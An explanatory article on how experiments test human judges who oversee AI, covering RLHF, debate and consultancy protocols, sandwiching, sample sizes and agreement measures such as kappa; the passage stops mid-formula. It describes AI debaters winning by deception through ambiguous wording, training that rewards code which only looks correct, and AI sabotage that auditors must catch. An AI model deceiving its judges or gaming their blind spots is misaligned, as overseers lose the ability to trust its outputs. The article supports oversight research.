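# Human judges in AI oversight: how social science tests their rationality, bias and reliability

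## Why does overseeing AI depend on human judges, and why study them by experiment?

In the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), human judges are people who evaluate a system's output, and developers use their verdicts to train or check the system. A judge might compare two answers from a chatbot, read a program written by a model, or decide which of two AI systems has made the better case for its answer. An oversight protocol is the fixed procedure that sets what the judge sees, who may argue and what happens to the verdict. Researchers study how often judges are right, in which direction they err, and whether a better protocol could make up for their errors. Part of this work is machine learning, but much of it is experimental psychology.

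Developers rely on people because nobody has managed to write down what people want as a set of rules. In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave the example of a principle against needless harm. Pushing someone over while shaking their hand violates the principle, but pushing them out of the path of a car does not. Almost anyone can tell these cases apart, but a programmer writing out the rule would have to define harm and need for every situation the system might encounter. Developers therefore collect human judgements on particular cases and train a model to reproduce them.

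### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that people will probably prefer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The model writes two answers, one recommending cold water and the other hot, and a judge picks the first. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The developer usually assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer, and if A leads by one point, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot further to produce answers that score highly.

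No person reads most of those later answers. The reward model scores them in the judges' place, using habits it learned from the judges. Given enough comparisons, the judges' random errors make the scores less precise but leave their order mostly intact. But if the judges share a bias, such as favouring a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model gives confidence itself a higher score, and training pushes the chatbot towards it.

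The wine stain is an easy case because the judge can draw on experience or try the advice on an old jumper. Code can be harder to judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), describes a model that writes programs for judges who cannot tell by reading whether the programs will run. These judges can reward only what looks right to them, such as a tidy layout or a reassuring comment. Training then favours programs that look right, whether or not they work.

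This failure requires no intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that has learned from human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best. They give four reasons why people answer wrongly even where a right answer exists. People judge quickly and with bias, for instance in favour of their own group. They lack specialised knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some problems, such as designing the best transport system for a city, need more computation than a person can manage. And sometimes the right answer depends on a community's customs, which a judge may not learn by asking the obvious question.

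Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. The general idea is to turn a hard question into easier ones. In Askell's example of a large set of industrial robots, a person watching could not tell whether the robots as a whole were doing a good job, but could tell whether one small movement by one robot would have a particular result.

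### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a scalable oversight protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and Askell illustrated it with a person who asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday. One debater, Red, suggests Alaska, and the other, Blue, suggests Bali. The person knows their own tastes but little about either place. Red objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, and the person picks Bali.

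That exchange may still be enough for a decision, even though it leaves out flights, prices and jet lag. The reasoning is that a skilled Red would have looked ahead, as a program does when it plays Go, and chosen the objection most likely to succeed. If Red's best line of argument fails, the others would have failed too. For example, if Red had complained that Bali is too hot, Blue would have answered that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. If Red had then said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, Blue would have replied that it is January. The inference depends on the debaters' skill, because weak debaters overlook important arguments and the answers get worse.

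Irving and Askell hypothesised that the best play in this game, meaning the argument a human finds most convincing, leads to true and useful answers. They were hopeful because following an argument is easier than devising one. A judge who could never have found the flaw in a claim may still recognise it when an opponent points it out. Askell described a debate about which bicycle to buy, where the buyer cares most about riding up the local hills. Once one debater has said that the red road bike climbs them more easily, the other can say nothing true that would outweigh this, and may as well concede. A debater could still lie, and the lie would fail only if the opponent could expose it and the buyer believed the opponent.

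For comparison, researchers use consultancy, a protocol in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong. In the holiday example, an adviser assigned to defend Alaska would mention only the passport. With no opponent to bring up the expedited service, the traveller would have to think of it alone. The difference in judges' accuracy between the two protocols therefore measures what the opponent adds.

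### Why the outcome depends on facts about people

The debaters are rewarded only for winning. Whether telling the truth helps them win depends on the judge, and Irving and Askell built their paper on that dependence. They imagined a biased judge who is willing to correct the bias once someone points it out, and another who can check facts but does not know where to look. Honest debaters can help both. They also imagined a judge who likes to hear a prejudice confirmed, and one whose confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes) is too strong for any correction to work. A skilled liar may be the most successful debater before judges like these.

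On this view, debate helps a strong judge by removing biases and adding reasoning power, but it magnifies a weak judge's flaws. Askell explained that the effect can also build up over time. A reasonable person who learns that a decision was biased revises it, and the revised verdict becomes a better training signal for the next round. But if people respond more readily to appeals to their worst instincts, the system learns to make those appeals and the signal gets worse.

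If the picture is right, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. Askell called the idea speculative. Irving and Askell called it only an intuition and gave two ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very large, leaving no sharp threshold. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them.

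The second possibility is harder to deal with in practice. A developer could test some judges on questions with known answers and then trust them on other questions if there were a single threshold. But if the threshold varies by question, a good score on one kind of material is weak evidence about any other kind, and people most need debate for questions that have no known answers to test against.

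Theory alone will not show how well people judge. Irving and Askell doubted that human judgement can be modelled as ideal reasoning with errors added, since moral verdicts come from a mixture of intuition, emotion and some reasoning. They proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge, because AI systems in 2019 could not sustain a debate in ordinary language. The debates would be on questions whose answers the experimenter knew but the judge did not.

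Irving and Askell had already tried this informally at OpenAI. In one trial, two experts debated whether PP and BPP, two classes of computing problem, are probably equal, with one expert lying on purpose. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert did not realise what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected an easy mistake. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Every judge identified the honest expert, including several who saw only the finished transcript. A couple of trials among colleagues cannot establish how often judges succeed, and Irving and Askell did not present them as data. But the first trial showed that a judge can misunderstand the question without the honest expert noticing, a problem that no improvement in the debaters' training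 algorithm would have revealed.

Experiments that use humans in place of AI debaters can mislead. Human experts may lie badly, from reluctance or lack of practice, so that the honest side wins for reasons that would not hold with an AI debater. Irving and Askell worried most that a protocol would succeed in an experiment and fail later. They also saw reasons to expect useful results. Experimenters can train judges or exclude poor ones, which a psychologist studying ordinary life cannot do. A finding that one form of debate beats another may carry over to stronger AI systems even if the exact accuracy does not. And if experiments show that people cannot judge some kinds of question at all, developers can stop AI systems from pretending to answer them.

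They set out seven research questions:

1. How well do people judge debates with no selection or training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without knowing the right answers?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question, and which ways of putting them, do people answer well?
6. Would restrictions on what debaters may say, or on their style, make debates easier to judge?
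7. Do groups judge better than individuals, and how should they work together?

Much of this work was modeled on research on superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals. Transfer between topics matters most for safety, because a developer who wants to use debate on questions with no known answer has to assume it.

Irving and Askell were asking for people skilled in designing rigorous experiments with human participants. They named a wide range of fields that might supply them, from experimental psychology to economics and law, and required no background in machine learning. Some people looking for careers in AI safety later complained that readers took the paper's title as an invitation to social scientists of every kind and level. The few posts available in the early 2020s, perhaps two a year at most, suited people with a doctorate in quantitative cognitive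 science who could also program. The complaint is fair about jobs, but the paper envisaged a much larger effort, with possibly tens of thousands of participants giving millions of short judgements, and many researchers to train and compare the participants.

### The research programme since 2019

Irving was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose agenda takes up the seven questions more precisely. UK AISI assumes that the model has more knowledge of its task than the people rating it, and that somebody could in theory establish how good its outputs are. The raters may have help from other AI systems, also weaker than the model, and the model is trained on the raters' verdicts. The institute then asks how to design this process so that the model produces good outputs even though the raters make systematic errors, which lean the same way and so don't average out. Some of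 the proposed studies involve trade-offs that the 2019 paper did not address. For example, giving raters more time may improve each verdict but yields fewer verdicts to train on.

The agenda also covers human auditors who check an AI system's work for signs of sabotage, a job that hardly existed in 2019. Nearly everything they see is harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare harmful case.

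UK AISI sets aside disputes about values by assuming that every output has a knowable quality. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues address these disputes in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), a proposal for a workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting. They ask what developers should aim for when values differ between people and change over time, and whether conversation with AI systems is changing those values. They also ask how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, and what human feedback measures.

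Decades of laboratory work have shown that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and that seeing a number before making an estimate pulls the estimate towards that number. If the same holds for people who judge AI output, the reward model scores used in RLHF depend partly on what else was on the judges' screens. Voudouris and colleagues state that these distortions contaminate the feedback behind commercial systems. They add that researchers have rarely applied this literature to open-ended text, so the size of the effect there still has to be tested by experiment.

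A fuller statement of the case followed in May 2026, from Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Human judgement, they argue, enters at every stage of training and use, from the choice of data to the supervision of AI agents at work, and its psychology has had strikingly little study. They name five bottlenecks:

- judgement is biased and varies with context;
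- people's values are plural and contested;
- attention is limited, as is the number of verdicts a person can give;
- people have limited powers of counterfactual reasoning, that is, of working out what would have happened if something had gone differently;
- people can verify only as much as their expertise allows.

Debate mainly addresses the last of these. It offers no obvious help with contested values, and reading a debate takes more attention than reading an answer. Users are already short of attention in everyday use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which a user stops looking closely at an agent's repeated requests for permission to continue.

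Funders have begun to act on this argument. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) lists cognitive science among the fields of the first 60 grants from a £27 million programme. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that leaving alignment research and the judging it requires to AI agents could go badly even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Much of the research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, and the people deciding whether to accept them would be liable to the same errors as the judges who trained the agents.

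## How can an experiment show whether a judge reached the truth?

An experimenter can mark a judge's verdict right or wrong only if somebody knows the answer, but developers most need human oversight on questions that nobody can yet answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, points out that if a reliable source of answers to these hard questions existed, developers would train on it directly and not need debate. Experiments therefore use substitute questions with a ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenter knows and the judge does not. How well the results apply to real oversight depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the questions developers care about.

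The simplest approach is to ask judges a question whose answer the experimenters know but the judges don't. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used detective stories with published solutions. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, and participants who had never read the story decided who was guilty.

Experimenters can also replace the AI debaters with people, as Irving and Askell proposed in 2019. Today's models can argue about most subjects, but UK AISI still recommends human stand-ins for any protocol too complicated for current models to carry out.

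A third approach, sandwiching, suits subjects that most judges do not understand. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. The model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, using whatever help the protocol allows. They may not consult the professional engineers who later check their verdicts. To save money, many researchers use an answer key instead of the engineers.

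Sandwiching works only while somebody is more capable than the model. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), AI has already passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of bounded, well-specified tasks. Other questions span so many specialities that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial remedy, in which each specialist only rules out options that are wrong according to their own field. With enough of these exclusions, researchers can estimate a model's accuracy, although each exclusion provides much less information than a full answer.

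### What makes a good test question?

Irving and Askell listed nine criteria for a task and considered two kinds of debate against them. In the single-pixel debate, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about which it is. They can mark rectangles on the photograph to support their claims, but the judge sees only the outlines. Each debater finishes by revealing one pixel, which is the only evidence that nobody can fake. In the expert debate, two specialists argue about a point in their field before a layperson, and one of them lies.

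| Criterion | Single-pixel debate | Expert debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The experimenter has the true answer | Yes | Roughly: experts agree, sometimes without proof |
| 2. The false answer is plausible | Yes: the judge sees almost none of the image | Depends on the question |
| 3. The debaters know more than the judge | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A full proof is too long for the debate | Yes: it would be a huge list of pixels | Usually |
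| 5. The judge can check some facts | One pixel from each debater | A short quotation from Wikipedia |
| 6. Nothing in the debaters' manner exposes the liar | No | Partly, if judges read a finished transcript |
| 7. Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Yes | No: suitable experts are scarce and expensive |
| 8. The task tests a known bias (optional) | No | Possible on some topics |
| 9. The task is realistic (ideally) | No | Yes |

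The fourth criterion matters because a debater who could write out the whole proof would win without having to answer the opponent. The fifth rules out questions like the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw, because the judge would have no way to choose between their claims.

In informal play, the honest player usually won the single-pixel debate by pressing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle the dispute. But Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could also identify the liar by asking each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player can describe what they see, while a human liar has to invent a consistent picture quickly. An AI system might do that easily, so a success rate that depends on human liars struggling to do it is weak evidence about debates between AI systems.

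The expert debate about the complexity classes P and BPP, which the liar won, failed because of a precaution meant to keep the debaters' manner from revealing who was lying. The experimenters had the debaters write nearly the whole transcript with little input from the judge, so the judge's misreading of the question went uncorrected. In the later debate about quantum computers, the judge could interrupt. This fixed the problem but weakened the precaution, because the other judges then read a transcript that the first judge's reactions had shaped. The quantum problem also had no proven answer, so the "true" side was the one that both experts believed.

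Other criteria conflict too. Under the first two, somebody must be able to answer the question but the answer can't be obvious, which rules out both very hard and very easy material. Informed people often disagree on realistic questions, especially ethical ones. Few people are both specialists and good liars, which makes it harder to recruit enough debaters. Irving and Askell's solution was to run many experiments, each meeting some of the criteria, and to start with artificial tasks. They acknowledged that this could miss problems that appear only in combination.

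An experimenter can sometimes test judges while knowing only part of the truth. In a well-known study of hiring, economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either white or African American, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference. An experimenter could therefore test whether debate reduces the difference in how judges treat résumés that are identical except for the name. Unlike the employers, though, the participants would know that they were in an experiment.

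### Does the winning strategy have to be honest?

Training rewards debaters only for winning, so Irving and Askell framed the experimental question as whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest, rather than how often honest debaters win on average.

Suppose that three out of four lying debaters are clumsy and lose to an honest opponent 90% of the time. The fourth has found a trick, such as an ambiguous phrase, and loses only 30% of the time. Across all four, the honest debater wins 75% of debates. That average doesn't predict the results after training, because training would spread the trick to every liar. The honest debater would then win only 30% of debates, unless it learned a reply.

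Experimenters can get closer to the best strategy by letting debaters practise and keeping those who win. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly from a university debating team and ranked the debaters on separate leaderboards for arguing correct and incorrect answers. They also told judges the right answer after each debate so that the judges could adapt to the debaters' tactics.

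An experimenter can deliberately vary the skill of AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models draft up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive one. They could then see whether judges became more or less accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Such a trend is more useful than a single accuracy figure because developers will keep making debaters more persuasive.

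Choosing the best of 16 drafts is a much weaker search than training, so applying the results to trained debaters is still an extrapolation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, caution that what matters is how debaters behave after being trained for debate itself. The models in such studies had also been trained to be honest, which may make them poor liars. One successful lie can be enough to reject a protocol, but failing to find one is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. UK AISI cites earlier experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters succeeded by using ambiguous wording or long arguments whose flaws were hard to locate.

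### Hidden text and real gaps in ability

Many experiments make the debaters more expert than the judge by letting them read material that the judge cannot, a setup called information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. Most readers given 45 seconds with the story had answered these questions wrong, and every reader given unlimited time had answered them right. The judge read only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose, up to 1.8% of the story per round. General knowledge rarely helped because the stories were fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

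This design meets most of the nine criteria, partly through small precautions. The software held back each speech until both debaters had finished, since the liar often took longer. Judges lost a little of their score for each extra round, because an endless debate would have revealed the whole story. The software also certified quotations as genuine. Khan and colleagues note that without such a check, a lying debater could make up a different story.

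But the judge in these studies lacks only the text. Anyone who could read the story would understand it, and a good quotation can settle the question at once. A judge overseeing a more capable AI system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. For example, the judge can read every line of a mathematical proof and miss the mistake.

Kenton and colleagues studied gaps in ability by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic questions with no hidden text. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone on most of the hidden-text comparisons, but its advantage was small or absent on the others. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, created a gap by giving a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge. Both studies used AI judges, which are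 convenient substitutes for people judging a more capable AI but may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Choosing a baseline

If a judge is right 75% of the time when using a protocol, that score alone doesn't show whether the protocol helped. One option is to compare it with the score of similar judges working alone. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% when they saw only the question and two possible answers. People who had read the stories scored about 89% on similar questions, which gives a rough ceiling. But when judges can't see the text, the score of a judge working alone is easy to beat, because almost any protocol that passes on some quotations gives the judge facts they would otherwise lack.

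An experiment can also compare judges' accuracy with that of plain deference, which means always accepting the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time. A protocol that brought them to 73% accuracy would have been worse than no oversight, even if they did much better than they would have alone.

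Even beating the model doesn't prove that people can catch its mistakes. Suppose a judge is certain of the answer to one question in five and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right on 75% of those, the judge scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%, without examining any arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspect this strategy explains part of the gain in a 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Their own study used questions whose answers people without specialist training were unlikely to know.

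In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, the experimenter normally assigns a single adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, with a persuasive model and a rater who can't tell when it is wrong. But a judge who always defers to such an adviser scores only 50%, so the comparison doesn't show how tempting it would be to defer to an adviser that is usually right.

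Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that consultancy is too weak a baseline. If debate beats it, that shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also object to using judge accuracy as the measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick correctly, so the judge would be very accurate without overseeing the AI at all.

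Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

*p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the same probability for the false answer. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the AI has no reason to be honest.

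Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried a version of this measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small AI model as judge. On a scale from −2 to 2, consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, while the judge alone scored 1.24, so talking to the adviser made the judge much easier to mislead. Human judges may be harder to mislead. In a study by Khan and colleagues, they were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 60% alone, though the consultant also gave them quotations from a story they couldn't read. The new measure still requires questions with known answers and models that lie well on request, and an average can hide the rare lie that does the most damage.

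The adviser can also pick its own side. This setup, called open consultancy, is closer to how people use chatbots. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the adviser chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. A judge who always agreed with it would have had the same accuracy. That baseline is demanding overall, but a judge can match it through blind trust, so Kenton and colleagues also reported accuracy on the questions where the adviser chose wrongly. A stricter version would train the adviser to convince the judge before the test began. Recchia and colleagues agree that this would be harder to beat, but they used an untrained adviser.

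### Test sets with known flaws

If an experiment scores only verdicts, a judge who rejects a flawed proof because of its clumsy notation scores the same as one who finds the false step. The first judge will probably miss the error in a flawed proof with cleaner notation. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs to know where the error is as well as which answer is right.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five sets of worked solutions for this purpose. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth mixes subjects, including law and Lojban, an invented language. For the science set, a model drafted a faulty solution to each graduate-level question, and specialists revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler, aiming to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. The specialists also recorded the step at which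 each solution first went wrong. For the programming set, a model planted a bug in working code, and the researchers ran the code to confirm that it failed.

A correct conclusion was a poor sign that the reasoning behind it was sound. The programming set included 648 AI-written arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked, and expert programmers found problems in 323 of them. A judge who accepted one of those 323 would have been right partly by luck.

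The medical set shows how unreliable an answer key can be. Clinicians with internet access answered 319 exam questions, taking a median of 29 minutes on each. Individual clinicians agreed with the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4 usually contradicted the key, which selects for faulty keys as well as hard questions. Agreement may also have been lower because most of the clinicians worked in Britain, while the exam was American, and because they had read GPT-4's answers. When the researchers later warned them that the model did badly on these questions, one clinician's agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%, though the others' did not change. The researchers excluded 97 questions on which neither clinician had chosen the official answer. This makes the key more trustworthy but probably also removes some of the hardest questions.

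### How many verdicts does an experiment need?

Suppose that judges are right 60% of the time under one protocol and 70% under another. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent verdicts needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

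The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much individual verdicts scatter, and the last is the square of the difference. With 350 verdicts per group, chance alone moves the observed difference by about 3.6 percentage points either way, and any difference above about 7 points is statistically significant. The experiment would therefore detect a true difference of 10 points four times out of five. With 50 verdicts per group, the threshold for significance rises to almost 19 points, and the experiment would miss that 10-point difference more than 80% of the time. Telling 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500 verdicts per group.

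The formula assumes that each verdict is a separate piece of evidence. Verdicts from the same judge aren't, because a careful judge tends to be right more often than a careless one. If each judge gives *m* verdicts with a correlation of *r* between them, a common correction divides the total number of verdicts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. In their test phase, Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from 21 judges, or about 45 each. With a correlation of 0.05, those verdicts would give about as much information as 300 independent ones for estimating how accurate people are in general. The loss is smaller when every judge works under both protocols, because differences in ability then largely cancel out.

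Verdicts on the same debate are also correlated. If the honest debater overlooks the best quotation, every judge who reads that transcript is likely to reach the wrong verdict. Having a thousand people judge one debate would precisely measure how often people judge that debate correctly, but it would give almost no information about how they would do on another.

Liu and colleagues asked each of their 369 participants for only one verdict, but the 68 dialogues came from four stories. In two stories the debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first, and in the other two that debater always spoke second. Judges were right 63% of the time in the first pair and 41% in the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but it could equally be that the second pair of stories was harder. Their main comparison, on the effect of rhetorical tricks, is less vulnerable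 to this problem because they gave the tricks to both sides within every story.

The researchers had also registered their main hypotheses before analysing the results, and none of these concerned speaking order. If a team tests 20 features of a debate that have no effect, each at the 5% level, it should expect about one to appear statistically significant by chance.

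## How is a judge's reliability measured?

Researchers use "reliability" to mean three different things. Agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same item. Consistency is how often one judge gives the same verdict when shown the same item again. Accuracy is how often the verdict matches the ground truth. A judge who always picks the longer of two answers is perfectly consistent, and agrees perfectly with anyone who has the same habit, but is right only when the longer answer is better.

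Developers can test a judge's consistency without an answer key or a second judge, by asking the judge to rate the same output twice, but they seldom do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeat ratings of an output by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one such test. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

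A repeat rate of 68% limits how well any model can predict the verdicts. Suppose there are no ties, each person has a settled preference, and each verdict independently matches it with probability *q*. Two verdicts by the same person on the same question then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.68 when *q* is 0.8. A reward model that predicted every settled preference correctly would still mispredict one verdict in five.

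Judges can also be consistent individually but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again. Every second score was within one point of the first. Agreement between people was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Staying within one point is a lenient test on such a short scale, but the results suggest that people had fairly stable ideas of similarity that differed from person to person.

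### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who both tend to pick the first answer will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers. Both pick the first answer in 60 pairs and the second in 20, so observed agreement is 80%. They disagree on the other 20, with each judge picking the first answer in half of them. Each judge therefore picks the first answer 70 times and the second 30 times. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick the first in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. On the usual scale, which *Whose Safety?* (2026) sets out, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect.

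The calculation of kappa doesn't use the right answers, so pairs of judges with the same kappa can differ widely in accuracy. If one answer in each pair is better, exactly one judge is right whenever the two disagree, and both are right or both are wrong whenever they agree. The judges' average accuracy is therefore 90% if all 80 shared verdicts are correct and 10% if all 80 are wrong, but kappa is 0.52 in both cases. Judges are likely to make the same errors when they have the same blind spot, for example when reassuring comments in a program keep both from noticing a bug.

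Kappa can also be low when people rarely disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether points in reviews of research papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of human reviewers' points, but kappa was only 0.12. On AI-written points, they agreed 87.6% of the time and kappa was 0.47. The kappa of 0.12 implies that they would have agreed on about 83% of the human reviewers' points by chance, as would happen if each scientist gave the same label to roughly nine points in ten.

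*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label dominates. Both sets of review points score above 0.8 on it. But this stability can mislead when the rare label is the important one. Suppose two auditors each flag 5 of 100 programs as sabotaged, and never the same program. They agree on 90 programs, and AC1 is 0.89, which would count as almost perfect. Kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance, which better reflects the auditors' lack of a shared idea of what sabotage looks like.

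Neither measure can help if nobody uses the rare label. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 400 user preferences still held in new situations, and both answered yes every time. Their agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined, so the check didn't show whether they would have recognised a preference that no longer held.

### How often do people agree about AI output?

How much judges agree depends heavily on the question they are answering. In *MKA* (2026), specialists marked AI agents' professional work against narrow pass-or-fail criteria. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a reply broke a particular rule. In other studies, judges gave an overall impression. Participants in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and those in *TaP* (2025) chose the better of two chatbot replies or declared a tie. For *GDPval* (2025), people compared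 finished work from their own occupation, some by AI models and some by human experts, and each comparison took them over an hour on average.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA*, November 2026 | Whether work met a narrow criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 (Fleiss' kappa, for several raters) |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, May 2026 | Whether a review point was correct | 85.8% | 0.28 (kappa) |
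| The same study | How significant the point was, on three levels | 59.9% | 0.31 (kappa) |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, May 2026 | Whether a reply broke a given rule | 88.9% | 0.76 (kappa) |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, February 2026 | Which argument was more persuasive | 56.0% | 0.12 (alpha) |
| *GDPval*, October 2025 | Which piece of work was better | 71% | Not given |
| *TaP*, June 2025 | Which reply was better | Nearly 80% | Not given |

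The studies differ in their raters and in the number of possible answers, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 99.8% and 56% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. People choosing the more persuasive argument agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The experts in *GDPval* did not reach consensus either, even with an hour's work. Breaking a question into narrow criteria probably makes agreement easier, but the quality of the verdict then depends on whether the criteria capture what makes the work good, and agreement on each criterion is not evidence that they do.

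### Which errors can more data cure?

Averaging more verdicts reduces noise but not systematic error. Suppose judges rate the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of *s* around an average that is *b* points too high. If *n* judges rate independently, the typical error of their mean is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). With *s* = 20 and *b* = 5, one judge is typically off by about 20.6 points and the mean of 100 judges by about 5.4, and adding more judges can't bring the error below 5.

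Majority votes can make systematic error worse. If 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of getting a question right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the question is misleading and each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A developer who looked only at the size of the majority would be equally confident in both verdicts.

Averaging ratings from several judges reduces noise. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated replies to questions about diabetes without knowing whether a chatbot or another clinician had written them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies and not from the raters. It was 0.27 for one clinician and 0.53 for the mean of three.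 A standard formula, *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the ICC for one rater, also gives 0.53 for three clinicians and predicts about 0.79 for ten.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a judge's error into three parts:

error = β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

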